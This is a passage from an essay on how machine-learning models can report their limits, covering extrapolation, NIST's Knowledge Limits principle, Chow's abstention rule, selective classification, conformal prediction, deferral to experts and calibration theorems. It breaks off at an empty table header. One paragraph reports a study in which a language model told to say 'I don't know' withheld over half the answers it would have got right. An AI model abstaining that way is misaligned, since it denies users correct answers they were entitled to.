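Yousefzadeh and Cao cite earlier studies in which people and models made more mistakes when they extrapolated, but they don't measure whether models are less accurate outside the hull in these three datasets. They consider a demand for such evidence irrelevant, and compare extrapolation to public spending. A law requiring a government to publish its accounts doesn't imply that the spending is corrupt. No automatic rule could pick out the corrupt items, but citizens can look for them once the accounts are published. Likewise, Yousefzadeh and Cao want the model to report every extrapolation and experts to decide which ones matter.

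This comparison is weaker than it looks. A citizen who reads that a ministry spent a fortune on wallpaper can judge the spending without much further evidence, but an applicant who learns that she lies outside a convex hull can't judge the decision unless she knows how often the model is wrong about people like her. If half of all applicants received the same notice, and the model was as accurate for them as for the others, the notices would cause worry and appeals without exposing any errors. Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend human review only where extrapolation is excessive, but deciding what is excessive requires the evidence they set aside.

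Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) also raise a mathematical objection in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue that with more than 100 features, nearly every new case lies outside the hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 features. They found a similar pattern in real images. When they described each image by 10 numbers from inside a trained network, 90% to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull, but with 30 numbers only 0% to 14% did. Networks often classify images outside the hull very accurately, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to whether a model will be right.

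Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that extrapolation can be common without being trivial. The veterans' data support the first point. They have 23 features, and about 85% of the test records lie inside the hull, so a report of extrapolation would single out a minority of patients. But for images and text, the hull test would flag almost every input, so its warnings would be no more useful than putting the same warning on every estimate.

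Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test cases do lie inside the hull in the last internal layer of typical networks. Measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The argument from rights is stronger if it asks models to report this closeness, because the applicant needs to know whether the model is likely to be wrong about her, and hull membership is only a rough guide to that.

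Even then, the applicant's right may conflict with other people's rights. Yousefzadeh and Cao accept that showing a patient the most similar training records could breach other patients' privacy, so they suggest naming only the features involved, such as age or weight.

### Stating limits so that others can test a model

Suppose the developers of the hospital's model never state an age range. Half of the patients under 40 with an estimated risk of 10% die, and the developers answer that they didn't intend the model for young patients. They could give a similar answer after any failure, so no result would count against the model. The model can be tested only if the developers state in advance the cases in which it should work. So if people should rely only on models that have passed tests, they should rely only on models with stated limits.

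Because all models are wrong, Box advised scientists in *Science and Statistics* (1976) to look for what is importantly wrong with a model and not to fuss over small faults. In the hospital's model, an error of half a percentage point for 60-year-olds is probably a small fault, while a fivefold error for patients under 40 is an important one. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), a manifesto from the first months of the covid-19 pandemic, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues asked modellers to be open about their assumptions, to test how far the results depend on them, and to admit when a question has no numerical answer.

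These demands fall on modellers, who can meet most of them in a written document. A document has the advantage of fixing the model's limits before anybody knows the results. A check inside the software can do the same if the developers settle its rule in advance. They can then claim that the model is accurate whenever the check raises no flag, and outsiders can test this claim on new patients. The developers would also need to publish how often the check raises a flag, since nobody could refute the claim if it flagged every patient. But the argument gives no reason to prefer a software check to a document, so it supports only the weak form of the legitimacy thesis.

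### NIST's Knowledge Limits principle

NIST's Knowledge Limits principle, under which a system declares the cases it can't handle, is the closest thing to an official statement of the strong form. Phillips and colleagues also give a shorter version, in which a system operates only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A program that went blank when the doctor typed in an age of 23 would satisfy the shorter version, but the doctor wouldn't learn why. Phillips and colleagues argue that declaring limits prevents misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs, which combines the concerns about reliance and rights. They don't discuss how to measure compliance because, they acknowledge, researchers had done little work on building or evaluating such systems.

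The Future of Life Institute, which supported the principle, asked NIST to call for more research on it and to make clear that a probability alone is not enough, because a single number combines several kinds of uncertainty. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories in its training data, so a bird classifier given a picture of an apple might return a 50% chance of a robin.

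Hyatt wanted systems to be free to answer at low confidence, but his proposed wording keeps the institute's rule that a system should operate only in the conditions its developers designed it for. It drops the demand for confidence only if the system provides a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. Under this wording, the system would list likely species for the blurred bird and refuse to classify the apple.

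NIST's final text kept the demand for sufficient confidence. Hyatt seems right about the blurred bird, since a birdwatcher can do more with two likely species than with none. The 23-year-old is a harder case, because the hospital has no records of such patients to check whether an estimate is well calibrated.

### Counterexamples to the strong form

A traditional glass clinical thermometer has a scale from about 35 to 42 °C, so it can't measure the temperature of a patient with severe hypothermia, who might be at 30 °C. Its leaflet gives the range, and nurses learn to use another instrument if they suspect hypothermia. A column below the lowest mark might count as a kind of report, but the thermometer gives no sign of trouble when it reads too high because the patient has just drunk hot tea, so the nurse has to ask. Doctors relied on these thermometers for over a century, and it would be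 strange to call all of that reliance unjustified. The strong form is therefore false as a claim about every kind of model.

The claim still fails if it is restricted to machine-learning models. The straight line that predicts toxicity from fat solubility also comes from data, and a chemist could reasonably use it with a one-sentence warning in the manual. With both the line and the thermometer, users can learn the main limits from a manual and can usually tell whether one applies.

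A model can also report its limits perfectly and serve an unjust purpose. Knowles and colleagues recount how Indiana automated its welfare system to save money, and how thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to because the system labelled them uncooperative. Suppose the state had used a model that predicted which claimants would make a mistake on a form, gave calibrated probabilities, and flagged every claimant unlike those in its training data. Even if every report were accurate, officials could use the model unjustly, to find people who deserve help but are bad at paperwork and cut them off. This example doesn't refute the legitimacy thesis, which holds that reporting is necessary for legitimate use, not that it is sufficient. But a hospital or a government can't defend its use of a model just by pointing to the quality of the model's warnings.

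It may be a mistake to call models legitimate at all. In political philosophy, a legitimate authority has the right to make decisions that bind other people, and a program can't hold such a right. The UK Post Office scandal, which Knowles and colleagues also discuss, supports this view. In 2000 the Post Office introduced accounting software that wrongly showed money missing from its branches. The Post Office assumed that the branch managers had stolen the money, and over 700 of them faced prosecution. The software didn't use machine learning, but the same thing could happen with a learned model. A warning that the totals might be wrong would have helped only if the Post Office had been willing to act on it.

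A warning can be ignored. Credit agencies, for example, let people attach a correction of up to 200 words to their credit report, but Knowles and colleagues know of no automated system that takes these corrections into account.

Societies already rely on institutions to deal with the limits of human experts. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that people, including experts, are poor at estimating their own overall ability, though they can tell better than chance whether a particular answer is right. Hospitals check doctors' qualifications, arrange second opinions and investigate complaints rather than wait for doctors to know their own limits perfectly. The Future of Life Institute warned NIST against treating human performance as an acceptable standard for AI systems. This seems fair, since a single model may make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

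The institutional view is probably right about who should answer for a decision, but reports are still necessary because an institution has to find out which outputs to doubt. If a patient challenges the hospital over an intensive-care bed, it can't deal with the complaint properly unless someone there can tell whether the model's estimate had any basis.

### When documentation stops being enough

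Documentation is enough for the thermometer, but it works less well as inputs become more varied. A manual can give a range for one variable. If a model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are over a million possible combinations, and no doctor could use a manual that listed which of them the training data covered. Software can check whether the data covered each patient's combination when it comes up.

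Documentation also fails when users can't tell whether a limit applies. A chemist can see that a compound isn't a simple alcohol, but a doctor can't see that the Hispanic patients in the training data were all between 30 and 40, and a loan applicant usually has no access to the training data.

High stakes alone don't rule out relying on documentation, since people's lives can depend on a thermometer. The stakes still matter because checks cost money and false alarms waste time. A film recommendation from outside a model's domain of validity spoils an evening at worst, so a warning system would hardly be worth building.

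The hospital's model receives varied inputs, the doctor can't check them against the training data, and a mistake could kill someone. Documentation isn't enough here, so the hospital also needs a check that runs for every patient and a report that reaches somebody who can act on it. (The same reasoning applies to auditors, since their verdicts are outputs too.) The check can be a separate program, but it will cover only the limits that software can detect. The hospital still needs a doctor to catch problems such as an inherited heart condition that has no field in the record, and that doctor must know about the condition and have the authority to overrule the estimate.

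## When a model should decline to answer

If the hospital adds a check for every patient, it also needs a rule for when to withhold the estimate. A strict rule withholds some estimates that would have been correct, while a lax one lets through too many mistakes. C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and most later work starts from the rule in his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

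### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstention costs c, which might be the price of getting the answer some other way. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

1 − p < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c.

Let the hospital's model predict either survival or death, and let c be 0.2, so that a mistake is five times as bad as an abstention. The model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds 80%:

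| Prediction | Confidence | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 98% | 0.02 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Survival | 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Death | 85% | 0.15 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Survival | 70% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Abstain |
| Death | 55% | 0.45 | 0.20 | Abstain |

Following the rule gives an expected total loss of 0.67 for the five patients, compared with 1.02 for always answering and 1.00 for always abstaining. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a model should never abstain if c is 0.5 or more.

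The prediction for the 23-year-old easily passes this test, because a 4% risk of death means 96% confidence in survival. The hospital might object that missing a death is much worse than a false alarm. If a wrong prediction of survival carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the expected penalty for predicting that this patient survives rises from 0.04 to 0.4, and the model should abstain. But both calculations assume that the 4% is correct. Chow's rule is the best way to use a trustworthy probability, but it doesn't help determine whether this one is trustworthy.

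### Coverage and selective risk

It can be hard to compare the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of declining to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Few people could say how many needless handovers are as bad as one crash.

Developers therefore often describe a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

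coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over all cases. Developers can cap the selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They used its highest output score as the measure of confidence. The last column below follows from their figures for coverage and risk:

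| Highest error rate allowed | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the photographs added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | – |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 8% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% | 25% |
| 15% | 76.8% | 14.8% | 42% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% | 56% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% | 70% |

Chow's rule applies to the last column. If the penalty for abstaining is c = 0.2, the network should stop answering when it has a 20% chance of getting the next photograph wrong. That happens between 49% and 65% coverage, where the selective risk is only 5% to 10%. A developer who took c = 0.2 to mean that a selective risk of 20% was acceptable would have the network answer many photographs that it gets wrong more often than not.

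A low selective risk doesn't prove that a system abstains well, because any system that answers only a few easy cases will have one. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking language models for a best guess after every abstention. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt asked it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong. But the forced guesses showed that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

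Zong and colleagues then asked for a confidence score, added some principles about honesty, and told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The model answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so p must exceed 0.7. A model that followed this rule with accurate confidence would be wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers, but GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5%. Either its confidence was too high or it didn't follow the rule.

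### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that produced few errors on past cases may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. It needs a set of m cases with known answers that played no part in training. It sorts them by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose the model answers n of the cases at this threshold and gets k of them wrong. The algorithm then finds the error rate b for which

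Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summing over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. Because δ′ is small, k errors or fewer would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above b. If b is below the permitted risk, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. It halves the range each time, so it needs about log₂ m attempts. Each attempt could produce a low error count by chance, so the algorithm divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, by the number of attempts to get δ′.

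Suppose the hospital sets aside 1,000 patients and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee is false. The algorithm makes 10 attempts, so δ′ is 0.5%. At one threshold, the model answers for 300 patients and gets them all right. The equation becomes (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.005, so b is 1.75%. The hospital can therefore promise an error rate of at most 1.75% at this threshold.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of at most 1%, to be met with 99.9% certainty. On new pictures, the system answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee is valid for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure reduces the share of cases the system can answer or makes the target unattainable. When the system answered 60% of cases on ImageNet, the larger collection of photographs used for the table above, ranking by the highest output score gave about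 10% errors. Ranking by how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave more than 20%. The guarantee applies to the answered cases as a group, not to each patient, and holds only while new patients come from the same population as the 1,000.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases too, but it returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, review the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis, with 99 held-out patients and a permitted error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

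1. Give each held-out patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90 as the threshold. (If this number isn't whole, round it up.)
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with 55% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot gets a list of two, while a patient with 92% for pneumonia gets a list of one.

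The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the 99 old patients and the new one are equally probable. If so, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or miscalibrated, though a bad model will produce long lists. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable, but if the hospital opens a trauma unit after collecting data on the 99 patients, new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

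In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of lists that contain the truth, here 90%, not the share of cases that a system answers. The difference matters if the hospital treats a list of one as an answer and a longer list as an abstention. Suppose 50 of 100 patients get a list of one, which is right for 40 of them, and the other 50 get longer lists that all contain the truth. Coverage is the promised 90%, but 20% of the single answers are wrong.

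### Conformal abstention for language models

A language model can phrase the same answer in countless ways, so nobody can check every possible answer against a threshold. Xu and colleagues score only the answer the model gives. Their simplest score is perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the words it produced. They calculate the score for n calibration questions and set the threshold by the conformal rule. For a new question, the system returns the model's answer if the answer's score is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know".

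This comes with two guarantees. One concerns participation: for a chosen rate of 1 − α, the probability that the system answers a new question is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With n = 99 questions and α = 0.5, that probability is between 50% and 51%. This guarantee doesn't imply that any of the answers are right.

The other guarantee concerns correctness:

P(right, given that the system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × r/n.

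Here r is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those r answers that fall below the threshold. Suppose the model gets 40 of the 99 questions right, and 32 of those 40 are among the 50 answers with the lowest perplexity. Then 1 − β is 32/41, or 0.78, and the bound is 0.78/0.51 × 40/99 = 62%. Of the 50 calibration answers below the threshold, 64% were right.

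The second guarantee is weaker than it looks, because its proof assumes that the model's probability of getting a new question right equals r/n, its accuracy on the calibration questions. Exchangeability implies only that this probability equals the average of r/n over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 99 questions, the accuracy on a single set can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the 62% is an estimate and needs its own margin of error.

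In a test with perplexity on one set of questions, both rates stayed above their bounds. Xu and colleagues built a better score from the model's internal activity, and they report that with it, 75% of the answers were right on average across six datasets. They tested fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Some earlier methods limit the probability that a system gives a wrong answer, counted over all questions, including those it declines. A system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong has an error rate of only 5% on this measure, although half its answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues reasonably consider the error rate among the questions answered more useful.

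### Learning without mistakes

All of these methods permit some wrong answers, but *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard that in principle permits none. A learner receives inputs one at a time, in an order that may be as unhelpful as possible. For each input, it must give an answer within a margin ε of the truth or return "I don't know" and then observe the outcome. A single answer outside the margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay below a fixed bound.

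One of their examples is a bar in which one customer starts fights and another, when present, prevents them. The learner has to predict whether there will be a fight. Suppose there are three customers, Ann, Ben and Cara, so there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. On the first evening only Ann and Ben come. Two of the six pairs imply a fight and four don't, so the learner returns "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which shows that Cara is the peacemaker. On the second evening all three come. Both remaining pairs imply peace, so the learner can predict it. If Ann then comes alone, the two pairs disagree, and the learner returns "I don't know" for the last time. The outcome observed after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one possibility, so with |H| possibilities the learner can return it at most |H| − 1 times.

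On the second evening, the learner answered correctly for a group it had never seen, because every remaining possibility gave the same answer. But this works only if the truth is among the possibilities. If Ann and Ben both start fights, the learner would conclude from a fight when Ann came alone that Ben is harmless, and would wrongly predict no fight the first time he came alone. Even a learner that meets this strict standard within its own assumptions is therefore not protected against frame uncertainty.

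The standard can also require a huge number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a learner that has to recognise one secret code of 20 binary digits. A learner that rejects every code until it is wrong makes one mistake, but one that must never be wrong has to answer "I don't know" to each new code until the right one appears, which could take over a million tries. They show that allowing a single mistake reduces the general bound on abstentions for |H| possibilities from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|), or from 9,999 to about 141 when there are 10,000 possibilities. The learner goes with the majority of the remaining possibilities when the minority is small, so if the majority is wrong, only that minority is left to search.

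Chance outcomes add to the problem. According to Li and colleagues, estimating a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, takes (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations. The hospital would need 738 patients of one type to estimate their risk of death to within five percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure. It has seen only 20 patients under the age of 40.

### Deferring to a person

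Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost. In a hospital, however, abstention usually passes the case to a doctor, who may also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes cost the same, the best system defers when

p ≤ e,

where p is the probability that the model's best answer is right and e is the probability that the expert is right about this case. The expert's time also costs something, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fee. If the fee is f, on a scale where a mistake costs 1, the system should defer when p ≤ e − f.

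Suppose the model is 90% sure about one X-ray, and radiologists are right about 97% of similar ones. If deferring carries no fee, the system should defer. On another X-ray the model is only 60% sure, but radiologists are right about 55% of similar ones, so the system should answer. The doctor then sees only the model's less certain answer. A system can therefore defer exactly when it should and still give a misleading impression of its own limits, unless it also reports its confidence, p.

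The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the 23-year-old's heart condition. The system needs past cases that show where doctors with such information did better, but it doesn't need the information itself. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the possible answers and train a single network to choose among them, using examples that include the expert's decisions.

Training the two parts together can help because it lets a simple model concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. In simulations with linear models and an expert who was good at one of two groups, this approach was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the model first and comparing confidences afterwards. In a test on photographs, simulated annotators based on real people's labels were right 95.2% of the time on their own, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The network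 labelled about half of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy.

These results depend on a record of the expert's decisions, but a hospital's doctors change from shift to shift. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### One probability for several users

A system often has several users, and abstention can be worse for some than for others. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a patient will go home by Friday, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. For a manager planning beds, abstention has a loss of 0.5, so the manager should use the prediction, which has an expected loss of 0.3. For a doctor deciding whether to book the patient's next treatment elsewhere, abstention has a loss of 0.1, so the doctor needs at least 90% confidence. A system that abstains below 80% confidence withholds a prediction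 the manager could use. It also gives the doctor predictions at 85% confidence that look as reliable as those at 99%.

If the system reports the 70%, both users can apply Chow's rule with their own costs. They can also tell whether a system with any given threshold would have answered. If the system instead declines to answer, they learn only that the probability was below its threshold.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, let the user choose a threshold τ, which corresponds to 1 − c. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and an abstention scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when the probability p that the answer is right exceeds τ. They trained a separate component to estimate p for each answer given by the language model Qwen3-14B. With this component, the model answered 30.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set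 of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With a filter based on its own calibrated confidence, it answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong.

They then applied the component to a different set of questions, NQ-Open, without recalibrating it. It still beat the filter, but a system that never answered would have scored higher than both. Reporting a probability is more useful than reporting nothing only if the probability is reasonably accurate. The doctor with the 23-year-old might have been better off with no estimate than with a baseless 4%.

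### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

When a model declines to answer some cases, its total error rate can fall while some people get worse results. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated.

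An invented example shows how abstention can make this worse. Suppose that 1,000 patients all have fluid around the lung, and 900 of them have a tube:

| Patients | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy if the model abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 700 | 20 | 130 | 50 | 92% | 97% |
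| Without a tube | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 45% | 33% |
| All | 720 | 60 | 155 | 65 | 88% | 92% |

The missing tube makes the model wrong and confident. Abstention therefore removes many of the untreated patients the model judged correctly and keeps most of the mistakes. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that abstention had worked.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers, both right and wrong, whose margins are closest to zero. They prove that when a group's margins follow one of a common class of symmetric distributions, which includes the bell curve, abstaining more raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. This fits their test on photographs of celebrities, in which the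 model had to identify hair colour and used gender as a clue. The worst-off group started below 50%, and its accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

The accuracy gap between groups can also widen when every group improves. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

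As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimise its error on whichever group it does worst on, instead of its average error. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy at similar rates for all of them, although small gaps remained in two of the datasets. This method requires developers to know each training example's group, so they would have to think of recording which patients have chest tubes. Setting a stricter threshold for patients without a tube would be easier, but it would fail in the example above, because the model's answers about them are least accurate when it is confident.

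Deferring to an unbiased person doesn't necessarily close the gap between groups either. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference in false-flag rates was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system deferred to this expert by comparing confidences, the difference rose to 0.449. With another simulated expert, who made more mistakes on tweets not in African-American English, it was 0.151. A hospital that wants to know whether deferral treats its patients fairly has to test the model and the doctors together.

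## Whether a system can know where it fails

Every rule for abstaining depends on what a system can find out about its own errors. Several theorems limit this, and they are the best argument that the strong form of the legitimacy thesis requires something impossible. But each theorem rules out something specific, so the argument depends on exactly what each one proves.

### A forecaster who must expect to be calibrated

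A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for everything that might happen and updates those probabilities as outcomes arrive. The forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets it considers fair would guarantee it a loss. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster is certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

Suppose the forecaster predicts rain one day ahead and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Choose some test days, for example all those with a forecast near 30%. Any rule for choosing them will do, as long as it uses only information available the day before. If p is the share of test days with rain and π is the average forecast for those days, then

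p − π → 0 with probability 1

as the number of test days grows. The proof uses the fact that the forecaster always expects tomorrow's error to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far. The errors should therefore cancel out. However, the "probability 1" in this result is the forecaster's own.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that all days are independent and have the same unknown chance of rain, and begins by treating every value of that chance as equally likely. After r wet days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains every second day, the forecast after 1,000 days is 501/1,002, or 50%, and it stays close to that. It never rains on the day after a wet day, yet the average forecast for those days is about 50%. Anyone watching the weather would notice the pattern, but the forecaster will never drop the assumption of independent days, because the initial probabilities gave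 no weight to any alternative.

The forecaster can't repair this by adjusting the forecasts to fit the record. Dawid shows that such an adjustment is incoherent, because the forecaster already knew the record when making the forecasts. He found this troubling, since poor calibration is possible and a rational person shouldn't give it zero probability. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane was less worried. He pointed out that coherence is a mild requirement, met even by somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. A complete set of initial probabilities would also have to anticipate every future discovery about the weather, which no real person can do.

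The theorem is about the forecaster's opinion of the forecasts, not how good they are. Dawid thought the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because people use such systems tentatively and change or discard them when they go wrong. The hospital's model makes no prediction about its future calibration, and a few lines of code could compare its past estimates with the actual deaths. But Dawid's result implies that this comparison has to be a separate procedure if the model is a coherent Bayesian one, because updating alone would never reduce the model's confidence that it is well calibrated.

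Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster might correct itself so well that it could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, closed this gap in a single page. He imagined weather that responds to the forecast. If the forecast is x, the chance of rain is

f(x) = x + ½ when x ≤ ½, and f(x) = 1 − x when x > ½.

A forecast of 10% leads to a 60% chance of rain, a forecast of 50% makes rain certain, and a forecast of 90% reduces the chance to 10%. No forecast equals the chance of rain that results from it, so no forecast can be exactly right.

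Oakes's argument proves that no forecaster is calibrated in every conceivable world. It doesn't show that any forecaster is miscalibrated in the actual world, where forecasts don't affect the weather. Patients' outcomes are slightly more like Oakes's weather, because a high estimate of risk may lead to treatment that saves the patient. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra later showed that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be approximately calibrated in the long run for any sequence of weather, even one chosen to make the forecaster fail, if each day's weather doesn't depend on that day's random choice. Such a forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather.

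### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that related theorems make a kind of arrogance compulsory for Bayesians ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose an agent watches an endless series of coin tosses and wants to know whether heads will turn up only finitely often. The theorems imply that a Bayesian agent must be certain that it will approach the right answer.

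Belot considers agents that are open-minded, meaning that after any finite run of coin tosses, some continuation would raise their confidence in a hypothesis above 50% and another would lower it below 50%. If the tosses keep alternating between these two kinds of continuation, the agent never settles on an answer and so fails to reach the right one. Belot shows that the sequences on which an open-minded agent fails are "typical" in the topological sense, yet the agent must assign the whole set of them a probability of zero.

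Sequences that are typical in this topological sense can still be extremely improbable. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads settles at 50% with probability 1, but in the topologically typical sequence it keeps swinging between almost 0% and almost 100%. Topology doesn't measure how often events happen, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its model will fail.

Philosophers have mostly defended the Bayesian. Adam Elga, in *Bayesian humility* (2016), points out that the argument doesn't work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may give failure a positive probability. Dawid's proof assumes the same rule, but he believed that his general conclusion would hold without it, so Elga's reply may not answer Dawid.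 Simon Huttegger replied that most of the worry disappears if we read the convergence theorems as claims about a large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* shows that success is topologically typical for several classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't.

The dispute continues. Nielsen and Stewart think that some critics have attacked a version of Belot's argument that he doesn't hold (*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*). The dispute has limited importance for the legitimacy thesis because Belot's target is a theory of ideal rationality, and a system can report its limits without being an ideal Bayesian agent.

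### No guarantee for each patient

The hospital might use conformal prediction to put an interval around each patient's expected length of stay. A promise of 90% coverage is compatible with 95% coverage for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, since

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

Out of 1,000 patients, the interval is wrong for 40 of the 800 in the larger group and 60 of the 200 in the smaller one. The "90%" on the screen is accurate across all 1,000 patients, but it misleads patients in the smaller group, where the interval is right only 70% of the time.

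A better promise would hold for each patient. Let C(x) be the interval for a patient with record x, Y the actual length of stay, and α the permitted error rate. The requirement is then

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

whatever the distribution of patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can do this. Any method that satisfies the requirement has intervals of infinite average length for almost every record that isn't common enough to recur exactly. If the record contains continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no earlier patient has exactly the same record as the new one. Unless the hospital assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, the earlier patients provide no information about this one.

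Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the intervals be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Out of 1,000 patients, about 5 intervals will then be wrong. Even if all 5 belong to the same group of 100, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that a method that must guarantee 95% coverage for every possible group of this size can't do essentially better than the crude solution.

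The cost depends on the size of the smallest group to be protected. The table assumes that the model's errors follow a bell curve. Its last column gives the number of held-out patients that the split conformal method needs before it returns a finite interval at all:

| Smallest group protected at 95% | Overall coverage needed | Width compared with an ordinary 95% interval | Held-out patients needed |
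|---|---|---|---|
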